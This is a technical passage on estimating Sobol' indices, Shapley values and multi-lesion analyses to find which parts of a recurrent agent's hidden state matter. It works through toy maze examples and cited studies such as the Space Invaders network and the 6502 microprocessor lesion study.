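$$\hat S_i = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v=1}^{N} f(B)_v\,\big[f(A_B^{(i)})_v - f(A)_v\big]}{V(y)}, \qquad \hat T_i = \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\big[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\big]^2}{V(y)}$$

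Here $f(A)_v$ is the output for row $v$ of $A$. The Jansen estimator compares pairs of states that differ only in component $i$, so any change in the output comes from that component, either alone or in interaction with the others. The Saltelli estimator uses matching rows of $B$ and $A_B^{(i)}$, which share only component $i$. If their outputs tend to rise and fall together, component $i$ must be responsible. Subtracting $f(A)_v$ removes the contribution of the overall mean. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) describes the Jansen estimator as current best practice.

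Suppose the toy's cue and marker are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so each still has mean 0 and variance 1. In half of the rows, the cue from $B$ equals the cue from $A$ and the score doesn't change. In the other half, the cue reverses and the score moves by 2, for a squared change of 4. The mean squared change is therefore 2. Halving it and dividing by the score's variance of 1.25 gives the correct total index of 0.8. In the Saltelli estimator, the two states share a cue but have unrelated markers, so their scores agree as often as they disagree and the products average to zero.

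With $N = 1{,}000$, the estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.025. With $N = 32$ it would be about 0.14, which is still small enough to tell the cue from the nuisance unit in most cases. In *Look at the Variance!*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) used $N = 32$ to find which of 121 regions of an image mattered to a classifier, which took 3,936 runs. In a separate test with 49 regions, the rank correlation with a 10,000-run ranking was 0.8 after 1,000 runs and 0.97 after 7,000, so a rough ranking needs far fewer runs than precise values do.

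Sampling error can also make the estimated total index smaller than the first-order index, which is impossible for the true values. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that the usual pair of estimators doesn't prevent this. For the toy's nuisance unit, where both indices are 0.2, the estimates could easily come out in the wrong order. One way to measure such errors is to repeat the whole calculation with different random seeds, as *Efficient emulation of nuclear ground states with neural-network variational Monte Carlo* (2026) does 100 times for a model in nuclear physics. Puy and colleagues recommend quasi-random sequences, which cover the space more evenly than random draws, unless interactions among many components dominate.

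The number of components largely determines how many runs the design needs. For a hidden vector with 128 units and $N = 1{,}000$, it needs 130,000 runs. Sorting the units into eight groups and swapping a whole group at a time reduces this to 10,000.

Grouping hides any interaction inside a group. If $c$ and $g$ form one group in the toy, the group's first-order and total indices are both 0.8, so they show no interaction. If $c$ and $n$ form the group instead, its first-order index is 0.2 and its total index is 1, which shows the interaction with $g$. Groups therefore work best when the experimenter has independent reasons to think their members belong together, as with the path channels of the Sokoban agent.

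### A cheaper screen

The Jansen estimator averages squared one-at-a-time changes, so *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) proposes beginning with a rough screen, in which the experimenter changes each component once from each of a few random states. If the results look promising, the experimenter can add more starting states and use the old and new data together to estimate the total index.

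The best-known screen is the Morris method, which repeats one-at-a-time changes from many starting states. The experimenter divides each component's range into a few levels and moves the components in turn by a fixed step, leaving each change in place while moving the next component. One pass through all the components is a trajectory. According to *The Uranie platform* (2018), which describes a software package for uncertainty analysis, 5 to 10 trajectories are usual. For 128 units, ten trajectories take 1,290 runs, about 1% of the number the full analysis needs. In *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025), researchers chose the Morris method over variance-based indices to save computation.

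The screen usually gives two numbers per component, the mean absolute elementary effect, $\mu^*$, and the standard deviation of the effects, $\sigma$. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) explains how to use them to sort components into three classes: negligible, linear without interactions, and nonlinear or interacting. In the toy, the cue and marker are $\pm 1$ and both have $\mu^* = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, while the nuisance unit has $\mu^* = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0$. The screen therefore ranks the cue and marker first. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) reports that Morris acknowledged the screen can't distinguish curved responses from interactions.

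With so few starting points, a screen can miss a component that matters only in rare states. If only 2% of a maze agent's recorded states are at the junction, ten starting points drawn from them will all miss it about 82% of the time, and the cue may then look negligible. The screen is therefore safer for choosing what to study first than for discarding components permanently.

### Setting up the analysis for a recurrent agent

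The experimenter has to decide what counts as a component, which output to measure, and when to perturb the state.

Single units are the obvious components, but principal components, directions found by probes, or groups of channels may be fewer and easier to interpret. Each component also needs a range of values. Drawing the values from recorded episodes gives indices for the agent's behaviour as a whole. Alternatively, one can start from a single recorded state and shrink each component towards a baseline by a random factor between 0 and 1, as Fel and colleagues did with image regions. This gives indices for behaviour around a single decision.

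*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues for using the probability that the policy assigns to each action as the output, since these probabilities determine behaviour. The raw score behind the probability is also worth measuring, because converting scores to probabilities can create interactions. If a logistic function turns the score into the probability of turning north, raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. A nuisance unit's effect on the probability would then depend on the cue even if the unit and the cue contributed additively to the score.

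The return, the total reward over an episode, is closest to what the agent was trained for but the hardest to use. Each run requires a whole episode rather than one evaluation of the policy. Puy and colleagues also caution that variance can poorly summarize an output whose distribution has several peaks, such as the final reward in Bakker's T-maze, which has only two possible values.

Randomness can also inflate the estimated indices. If the environment or the policy draws new random numbers in every run, two runs can differ in return even when the swapped component has no effect, and the Jansen estimator attributes the difference to the component. If this randomness accounts for 60% of the variance in return, every component with no effect will have an estimated total index of about 0.6. *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*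 (2020) describes the common remedy of using the same random seed in all runs, although the indices then apply only to that seed. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes an alternative that treats the seed as another independent factor, so that the variance due to randomness is estimated separately.

The last decision is whether to perturb the state once or at every step. After a single perturbation, the agent's update may undo the change, so the index reflects both the component's influence and how long the change lasts. Perturbing the component at every step prevents this, but if each step's value is a separate factor, 128 units over 50 steps give 6,400 factors, and the design takes 6.4 million runs at $N = 1{,}000$. *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) shows how to treat a whole random function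 as one input. If the experimenter swaps a unit's entire 50-step trajectory as one factor, the design again takes 130,000 runs, though each is now 50 steps long.

### Applications to neural networks

No published study seems to have computed Sobol' indices for the parts of a recurrent agent's own state, but researchers have applied the method to several other kinds of network since 2025.

Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, trained a small feedforward network to predict diabetes from eight clinical measurements. Using up to 65,536 sample points, they found that glucose, body mass index and age influenced the prediction most. A new network trained on these three and insulin reached about 80% accuracy on test cases, compared with 82.5% for all eight measurements and about 69% for the other four. They also computed sensitivity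 indices for the first hidden layer and found that blood pressure and insulin had a very large influence there, which weakened before the output. An input can therefore strongly affect a network's hidden layer without much affecting its prediction.

Researchers can apply the method to large image networks by choosing fewer factors than there are pixels. Miao and Matveev consider it practically impossible for these networks, but their objection holds only if each of the thousands of input pixels is a factor. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, used the settings of several image alterations as factors and grouped them by type of alteration. Their outputs were the activations of units inside three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. To check the results, they disabled the units most sensitive to an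 alteration and tested whether the classifier became biased towards the classes that their analysis had linked to that alteration. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses the same decomposition on a language model's activations, with three variables in the prompt as the factors. Analyses like these can show what makes a unit respond, but not whether the unit affects behaviour.

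Reusing existing data also saves computation. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) gives a method for estimating first-order indices from recorded inputs and outputs, without a special sampling design. It covers two analog neural networks, one with about 10,000 parameters and one with about 200,000. The paper leaves interactions for future work, although it describes them as likely to matter in such networks. For the toy agent, this method would return a first-order index of zero for the cue.

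Reinforcement learning offers one close case. Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence*, trained a policy that adjusts a coefficient in a simulated flow to account for eddies too small for the simulation to resolve. The policy's input is a spectrum of the strength of the swirling motion at each spatial scale. The first-order and total Sobol' indices were highest for the largest scales, followed by the smallest simulated scales, and the middle range had little influence. The policy is a feedforward network, so it carries no state from step to step. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies Sobol' analysis to trained agents, but the factors are two settings of its own attention measure.

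The closest example for a recurrent network's internal state is *COCKATIEL* (2023), which covers a long short-term memory network trained to classify film reviews, as well as a transformer. As *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains, the method breaks the network's last internal representation into a small number of "concepts", multiplies the strength of each by a random number between 0 and 1, and computes total indices for the prediction. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same approach for image networks. An experimenter could apply the method to an agent's hidden vector with little change.

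### Influence over the sampled range

Such an experiment would measure influence over the range of states the experimenter chose to sample. If the toy's nuisance unit had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its contribution to the variance would rise from 0.25 to 1, and its total index from 0.2 to 0.5. The cue's index would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, although the agent would be the same.

Fel and colleagues ran into this problem when ranking the words of film reviews by their importance to two text classifiers, one of them a recurrent network (a long short-term memory network). They tested each ranking by deleting the top-ranked words and measuring how far the prediction score fell. For the recurrent network, removing one word at a time produced the best ranking, scoring 0.440 (lower is better) against 0.523 for the total indices. The random masks used to compute the indices removed half of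 the words on average, often including those that decided the classification, so the indices reflected how the network handled badly damaged sentences. When the masks removed far fewer words, the total indices did about as well as the one-at-a-time test.

Since the indices are shares, they also don't measure general sensitivity. If every coefficient in the toy's score were ten times larger, any disturbance would have ten times the effect, but the indices would stay the same. An experimenter should therefore report $V(y)$ alongside them.

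A total index also does not show the direction of an effect. Fel and colleagues proposed giving the index the sign of the change in output when the component is removed. That works for a component that consistently raises or lowers the output, but the toy's cue does neither on average.

A high total index is thus evidence that a component influences the output, but not that the agent relies on what the component stores. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) tried to separate the two in the language model GPT-2 small as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one part of the network with its output on a different prompt, or with zero, and calculated an index of the Jansen form for each intervention. They argue that a part carries content the task requires if swapping its output gives a higher index than zeroing it. For the model's first feedforward block, the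 swap index was 2.3 times the zeroing index (roughly 0.18 against 0.08). This block ranked first in their analysis, but between 9th and 13th of 24 on three standard measures of importance.

The toy agent shows that a larger effect from swapping a component than from zeroing it is not enough to establish specific reliance. Swapping the cue gives an index of 0.8 and zeroing it gives 0.4, but the nuisance unit has the same ratio, with 0.2 and 0.1. Random swaps produce twice the mean squared change that zeroing does for any component with a mean of zero and a proportional effect on the output, whatever the component stores. Guo and colleagues chose similar prompts for their swaps, which probably lowers the ratio, so their 2.3 may well reflect something real.

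A second experiment by Guo and colleagues tests more directly what information each part carries. Each statement has a subject, such as a person, and a relation, such as "is a citizen of". When both differed between the two prompts, swapping the first feedforward block gave an index of 0.214. This fell to 0.081 when the prompts had the same relation, but only to 0.172 when they had the same subject. For a later attention layer, the index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 with the same subject and barely changed with the same relation. These results are much better evidence of what each part carries. But two prompts with the same relation probably also produce more similar outputs from the first block, so some of the drop may come from a smaller disturbance. Measuring how much would require swaps of equal size.

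## Parts of the state that matter only together

Two components interact when changing both has an effect different from the sum of their separate effects. A one-at-a-time test cannot detect this, and a total index includes the interaction but does not show what kind it is. The kind matters because removing a single component can make it look irrelevant when the agent depends on it, or essential when it only suppresses another component.

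### Gating, redundancy and opposition

One component gates another when it determines whether the other has any effect. The toy agent's cue and junction marker gate each other. At the junction, removing either one lowers the score by 1, and removing both lowers it by no more than 1.

Two components are redundant when they do the same job and either alone is enough. Suppose a maze agent stores its cue in two units, $a$ and $b$. Both are 1 after a north cue and 0 after a south cue, and the agent turns north if either is 1 (an OR rule). In an episode with a north cue, setting either unit to zero changes nothing because the other is still 1, but setting both to zero makes the agent turn south. Removing one unit at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although together they are the agent's entire memory of the cue.

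Under the OR rule, removing one copy of a north cue has no effect, because the other copy still makes the agent turn north. Adding a copy does have an effect: in an episode with a south cue, changing $a$ from 0 to 1 is enough to make the agent turn north. If the agent turned north only when both units were 1, removing a copy would have an effect but adding one would not. It is therefore worth testing a stored cue in both directions before concluding that a unit has no influence.

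Two components are in opposition when one cancels the effect of the other. Suppose that a unit $d$ pushes the agent to stand still and a unit $s$ suppresses that push. Removing $s$ alone stops the agent. Removing $d$ alone has no effect, because $s$ was already cancelling it. Removing both also has no effect, because the push is gone too, so a second removal can repair the damage from the first.

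### The Shapley value

To find interactions like these, an experimenter has to remove components in combination and then divide the results among them. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, is a rule for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Here the players are the components and the proceeds are the agent's performance. Let $v(S)$ be the performance when only the components in the set $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

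$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\big]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $R$ in which the $n$ components could be added to the agent, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of components added before $i$. The value is the average improvement from adding $i$.

The two copies of the cue can be added in only two orders. If $a$ joins first, it raises the success rate on north-cue episodes from 0 to 1. If it joins second, $b$ has already raised the rate to 1, so $a$ adds nothing. The average contribution of $a$ is 0.5, and $b$ gets 0.5 for the same reason.

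| Interaction | Drop when removing the first, the second, or both | Shapley values | Pairwise interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating (cue, marker) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |
| Redundancy (copy $a$, copy $b$) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Opposition (suppressor $s$, driver $d$) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | +1 |

Gating and redundancy produce the same Shapley values, although the single removals give opposite results. To tell them apart, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, use a pairwise interaction:

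$$I_{ij} = \phi_{(ij)} - \phi_{i\bar{j}} - \phi_{j\bar{i}}$$

The first term is the value of the pair treated as a single component. The second is the value of $i$ when $j$ is always missing, and the third is the value of $j$ when $i$ is always missing. The result is positive if the pair contributes more than its members do separately, and negative if they overlap. Opposition has the same positive interaction as gating, but differs in that the driver's Shapley value is negative.

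The Shapley value follows from a few requirements. Interchangeable components must get equal values, a component that never changes the performance must get zero, and the values must add up to the difference in performance between the intact agent and one with every component removed. The derivation also needs a rule for combining games. The requirement on the sum protects against redundancy. *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) points out that if removing all the units does harm, at least some of them must get a nonzero value, which gradient-based measures do not guarantee. But the values shrink as the number of copies grows. With 20 copies of the cue, each would get only 0.05, which an experimenter could easily mistake for noise.

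All but the smallest agents have too many possible orders to test them all, so researchers take a sample. They remove the components one at a time in a random order and measure performance after each removal. They credit each drop to the component just removed, then average each component's drops over many random orders. For a copy of the cue, the drop is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so 1,000 orders give a standard error of about 0.016. For a hidden vector with 128 units, 1,000 orders would need about 129,000 measurements, almost the same as the 130,000 runs for a full set of Sobol' indices with $N = 1{,}000$. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) reduces the computation for large image networks with an algorithm that adapts its sampling as results come in.

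### Lesioning evolved agents

Researchers have long studied agents with recurrent controllers by removing several parts at once. They call each removal a lesion, a term from neurology. They usually lesion whole neurons or the connections between them, which changes the network itself and not just the values it carries forward.

An early method dates from 2000, when Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, proposed predicting the performance of a lesioned network from a weighted sum:

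$$\hat P = f(c_1 m_1 + c_2 m_2 + \dots + c_N m_N)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, $c_i$ is the neuron's contribution, and $f$ is a curve that never decreases. The algorithm alternates between fitting the curve and fitting the contributions until the predictions stop improving.

The first test of the new method used a recurrent network of ten neurons designed to be difficult. It contained redundant neurons, a pair that together switched another neuron on, and a neuron whose activity followed the network's performance without affecting it. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed the redundant neurons, and correlating activity with performance gave a high score to the neuron with no effect. The new method avoided both errors after training on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions. Its predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.998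 with actual performance.

They then turned to agents whose fully recurrent networks had evolved to forage and navigate. Each network had developed a "command neuron" that switched the agent between modes of behaviour. The researchers cut the motor neurons' signals to the rest of the network but left their control of movement intact, so they could tell whether a neuron that drove the agent's movements was also part of its memory. In some agents, the memory behind the switching depended on feedback from the motor neurons, and the method assigned those neurons substantial contributions. In an agent with a position sensor, which didn't need the feedback, their contributions were close to zero.

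Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) developed the approach in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, calling it functional contribution analysis. On evolved agents, it predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single-lesion results did. They also applied it to individual connections to find the part of a network that accounted for most of its performance.

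However, a weighted sum cannot represent every interaction. An agent might have one unit that biases it towards north and another that biases it equally towards south, so the cue determines which way it turns. Removing just one unit makes the agent always turn the same way and fail in half of its episodes, but removing both restores the balance, and it always succeeds. In the 2000 formula, each unit needs a positive contribution to account for the damage from removing it alone. Removing both then lowers the sum further, so the predicted performance cannot recover.

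Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values, a method now called multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. Kaufman and colleagues prefer it to methods that minimize prediction error because its requirements determine a unique set of values. The original version needed the performance, measured or estimated, under every combination of lesions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants that need less computation and tested them on foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements.

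Where experiments are expensive, a statistical model can predict the results for untested combinations. Kaufman and colleagues did this with published data on the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and tested how well the worm found an attractive chemical. The data covered 31 of the 256 combinations of eight neuron pairs, and the model explained 65% to 80% of the variance in experiments it had not been fitted to. One pair, called ASH, had a negative value, so on average a worm was better at finding the chemical without it. Other experiments have shown that ASH helps the worm avoid toxins, so its negative value applies only to the task on which performance was measured.

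### The Space Invaders network

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) gives the most detailed comparison of single and multiple lesions in a game-playing agent. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network that plays Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their laser shots. A separate network compressed each screen to six numbers, and the agent received the numbers for two screens at a time. The agent had 19 neurons and 51 connections, including at least one from a neuron back to itself, which carries that neuron's activity from one step to the next.

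The agent was a weak player but had learned something, scoring 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human. When Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise instead of the game, or shuffled its connection weights, its average score fell to 175 or below.

They began with single lesions and had the agent play 8,192 games after each one. Removing input neuron −1 or −9 (negative numbers denote inputs) did more damage than removing any other neuron. Removing neuron 0, which cut all 11 of its connections, including a loop to itself, did almost no harm. Yet cutting only that loop ruined the agent's play and was the most damaging of the 51 single-connection cuts.

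Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and its inhibitory self-loop opposes that excitation, keeping its activity low enough for other actions to be selected. When only the loop is cut, the input from −4 raises neuron 0's activity until it overrides the other outputs, and the agent stops acting and loses points. If the connection from −4 is cut as well, nothing excites neuron 0 and the score recovers. Removing the whole neuron cuts both connections. Neurologists call such a recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect, which was first described in cats. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that evolution could have deleted the harmful input but instead added a loop to cancel it.

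The self-loop helps carry the agent's state, and cutting it did more damage than cutting any other single connection. But this damage isn't evidence that the loop stores anything about the aliens or their shots. The agent depends on the loop because without it an unhelpful input would take over.

For the multiple lesions, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections. This gave about 70,000 combinations, each tested in 16 games, or roughly 1.1 million games. The self-loop had a high positive Shapley value, and the connection from −4 to 0 was the only one with a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made no particular difference. The two had the strongest positive interaction of any pair of connections, as in the opposition row of the table. Among the neurons, neuron 0 now ranked first.

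Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute neuron 0's high rank to its self-loop, but the opposition between the loop and the harmful input from −4 can't fully explain it. Removing neuron 0 removes both, so the analysis of neurons never included a network with the harmful input but no loop. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network had almost no effect, so its high average must come from networks in which other neurons were also missing.

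Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a value of 80 as about 23% of the network's performance, on the grounds that the values add up to 337. This is correct only if the agent scores zero with every element removed. If it could still score some points in that state by firing blindly, the values would add up to less than 337.

They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the neurons' activities. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the Shapley values showed no such relation. The agreement between score loss and correlation change is weak support for the single-lesion ranking because both measurements come from the same lesioned networks. A lesion that upsets activity throughout the network is likely to lower the score whatever the lesioned part was doing, so general sensitivity would also produce this pattern.

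### Damage without function in a microprocessor

Opposition is one reason damage can be a poor guide to function. Jonas and Kording demonstrated another in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on. Each time, they checked which of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall the processor could still start.

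Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and about as many others could each be disabled without effect. Another 200 were each needed for two games, and 186 for only one. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that the last group contains "Donkey Kong transistors", because each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use. A transistor needed for just one of the three games probably belongs to a circuit that the other two happen not to need while starting up, and the pattern is unlikely to hold for other games.

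A basic check for general fragility would not rule out the 186 transistors, since disabling them leaves two games unharmed. An effect limited to one task is therefore not enough to show what a component does. Similarly, if erasing a unit of an agent's memory harms its performance in one maze but not another, the unit may store the goal's location, or it may take part in a general operation that only the first maze requires.

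Lesioning transistors in combination would not have solved the problem with the microprocessor study, which Fakhar and Hilgetag cite as a warning against single lesions. It would have measured each transistor's contribution to starting Donkey Kong more accurately, but it would not have shown that a transistor was part of an adder. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that the Shapley value doesn't show what an element computes, and they recommend using single lesions to test definite hypotheses rather than to map functions. Jonas and Kording suggest simplifying the behaviour instead. If the processor had repeated the same arithmetic operation at every step, the lesions would have been much easier to interpret.

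### Larger networks and the cost of combinations

More recent work has extended the method beyond a single score. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) used lesions at several sites to estimate contributions that vary over time, which suits a recurrent network whose units may matter at one step and not at the next. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) presents software that calculates a separate Shapley value for every element of a network's output, such as each pixel of a generated image. For an agent, the equivalent would be a value for each possible action, which would show whether a component makes the agent more likely to move north or south, whereas a value based on the total score shows only whether the component helps.

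The software works on networks far larger than the Space Invaders agent. In Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many expert subnetworks, the analysis identified experts specialized in particular languages. The analysis takes longer when there are more elements or when each measurement is slower. An agent's hidden vector is quick to analyse if the output is the policy at one step. If the output is the total reward, each combination of elements requires at least one whole episode, and usually many.

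### Averages over damaged networks

Shapley values also don't clearly describe the agent in normal operation, because most of the measurements behind them come from heavily damaged networks. When 51 connections are removed in random order, an average of 25 of the other 50 are already missing when a given connection is removed. That connection is removed first in only one order out of 51, so about 20 of the 1,000 sampled orders measure its effect on the otherwise intact network. For example, the connection from −4 to 0 is harmless in the intact agent, and its negative value comes from networks that had already lost the self-loop.

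*Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, a review of experiments on monkeys, raises the related concern that any perturbation, by adding or removing activity, may force the brain into a state that does not occur naturally. Removing many parts at once presumably makes this more likely. The kind of lesion also matters, since zeroing a unit can leave the network in a very different state from replacing the unit's value with a typical one.

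Averaging can also hide a dependence that single lesions would reveal. In the agent with two balanced biases, each unit lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points when it is added first and raises it by the same amount when it is added second. Both Shapley values are therefore zero, even though removing either unit makes the agent fail in half the episodes.

Some damage is unavoidable, because an experimenter must remove more than one copy of a redundant memory to detect it, but the experimenter can limit the damage by removing only single connections and pairs. The Space Invaders network has 51 connections and 1,275 pairs of connections, so this would mean testing 1,326 combinations, compared with about 51,000 for the Shapley analysis of its connections. For the same total number of games, each combination could be tested in nearly forty times as many, and every tested network would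 have at least 49 of its 51 connections. This would be enough to detect two copies of a cue, the balanced biases, and the opposition at neuron 0. It would miss a cue stored in three copies, because removing any two would leave the third intact.

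## Correlated components and states the agent never reaches

The Sobol' decomposition assumes that components are independent, but the hidden units of a recurrent network are not. The network computes all of them from the same previous state and observation, so whatever changes one unit usually changes many others. Units that store the same memory depend on each other even more strongly, because they change together in every episode.

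Without independence, the shares of variance no longer add up to 1. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, illustrate this with a weighted sum of two correlated components. Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$, where each component has mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Given $x_1$ alone, the best guess for $x_2$ is $0.5\,x_1$, so the first term of the decomposition is $1.5\,x_1$. Similarly, the second is $1.5\,x_2$. These add up to $1.5\,y$, so the term for the pair has to be $-0.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$. This term looks like an interaction, although the function has none. The three terms have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which total 5.25, but the variance of $y$ is only 3.

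### Two units with the same cue

Suppose a maze agent stores its cue in two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are both $+1$ after a north cue and both $-1$ after a south cue. The score for the turn is $y = h_1$, so the network never uses $h_2$.

The value of $h_2$ determines $h_1$, and therefore $y$, so the first-order index of $h_2$, the unused unit, is 1, the same as for $h_1$. The total index is 0 for both units, because fixing either one also fixes the other. If the components were independent, the total index could not be smaller than the first-order index.

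The result changes if the experimenter draws the two units independently, as in the sampling scheme with matrices $A$ and $B$. Only swapping $h_1$ changes the score, so both indices are 1 for $h_1$ and 0 for $h_2$. This correctly identifies $h_1$ as the unit that the network reads. But in half of the sampled states, one unit stands for north and the other for south, which never happens in normal operation.

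Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, worked out the same example for normally distributed components with any correlation. The table gives the values for perfect copies and for a correlation of 0.9.

| Measure | Perfect copies: $h_1$, $h_2$ | Correlation 0.9: $h_1$, $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1, 1 | 1, 0.81 |
| Total index | 0, 0 | 0.19, 0 |
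| Shapley effect | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.595, 0.405 |
| Either index, units drawn independently | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

### What an observer learns and what the network reads

These numbers are consistent because they measure different things. The first-order index over natural states measures how well an observer who knew only that unit could predict the score. Independent resampling measures how the score changes when an experimenter sets the unit to a new value and leaves the others alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws the same distinction for methods that divide a single prediction among a model's inputs, and notes that the two results agree only when the inputs are independent.

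Researchers have argued for years about whether to fix some inputs and draw the rest from their distribution given the fixed values, or to ignore those values when drawing the rest. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a function that takes two identical binary inputs and returns the first. If the calculation accounts for what each input reveals about the other, the unused one gets half the credit. They treat importance as a causal question, so they draw the remaining inputs from their normal joint distribution, ignoring the fixed values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also reports the opposing view of Aas, Jullum and Løland, that drawing inputs this way evaluates the model on combinations that never occur and can greatly exaggerate the importance of highly correlated inputs.

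Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the observer's version still gave it some importance because it correlates with the inputs. In a model of loan defaults, changing the features that the forced version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk far more than changing those that the observer's version ranked highest. The observer's version was better at finding which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. There the goal was to learn about the genes, and the fitted model had used only some of the genes in each correlated group.

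Reliance is a property of the model, so the forced version is the relevant one for an agent. The observer's version is closer to a probe, since it shows where information is present. It cannot determine which copy the network reads, because when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are perfect copies, $y = h_1$, $y = h_2$ and $y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$ all fit the recorded behaviour equally well.

### Shapley effects

Shapley effects divide the output's variance among dependent components. They average over all orders, like the Shapley value of a lesioned part, but the worth of a set $S$ is the share of variance that an observer could explain by knowing the components in it:

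$$v(S) = \frac{V\big(E[y \mid x_S]\big)}{V(y)}$$

The two copies of the cue get 0.5 each, as redundant units do under lesioning. The effects are never negative and always add up to 1. When the components are independent, the rule splits each interaction equally among the components involved. The toy agent's cue and marker therefore get 0.4 each, and the nuisance unit gets 0.2.

The equal split does not show why a component gets credit. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that Shapley effects cannot distinguish interaction from dependence. If the score were just $c \cdot g$, with an independent cue and marker, each would get 0.5. The two copies also get 0.5 each, although the network reads only one of them, whereas it would need both the cue and the marker to compute the product. A value near zero is easier to interpret. According to Iooss and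 Prieur, it means the component contributes little to the variance through either interaction or dependence, although each copy of a cue also gets only a small share when there are many copies.

Shapley effects are harder to estimate than ordinary Sobol' indices. Combining components from two natural states generally doesn't produce a natural state, so *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) keeps some components of one state and draws the rest from their distribution given those components. For a trained agent's hidden vector, this distribution is unknown, and the experimenter has to estimate it from recorded episodes. Sometimes the kept components also determine the rest, leaving nothing to draw. In an example from Owen and Prieur, two components take only the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

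### Pick-and-freeze for inputs that change over time

Researchers call it pick-and-freeze when they hold one component fixed and pick new values for the others. The Saltelli estimator does this for independent components. Grandjacques, Janon and colleagues (2014), in *Pick and freeze estimation of sensitivity indices*, extended the idea to inputs that depend on each other and vary over time, and applied it to heat exchange in a building. The output at step $t$ may depend on everything that came before, as in a recurrent agent, so their index covers an input's whole history:

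$$S_t = \frac{V\big(E[y_t \mid x_0, x_1, \dots, x_t]\big)}{V(y_t)}$$

They estimate it as follows:

1. Simulate two independent histories of all the inputs.
2. In each, predict the other inputs from the whole history of the chosen input by linear regression.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values in the second history. This leaves residuals that are independent of the chosen input.
4. Run the model on the first history. Then run it again with the same history of the chosen input, but give the other inputs their predicted values plus the residuals from the second history.
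5. Repeat with many pairs, and divide the covariance of the two outputs by the output's variance.

For the imperfect copies in the table, freezing $h_2$ gives a prediction of $0.9\,h_2$ for $h_1$. The two runs share only this part, so their covariance is 0.81, which matches the first-order index. Both measure what an observer could learn from a unit's history.

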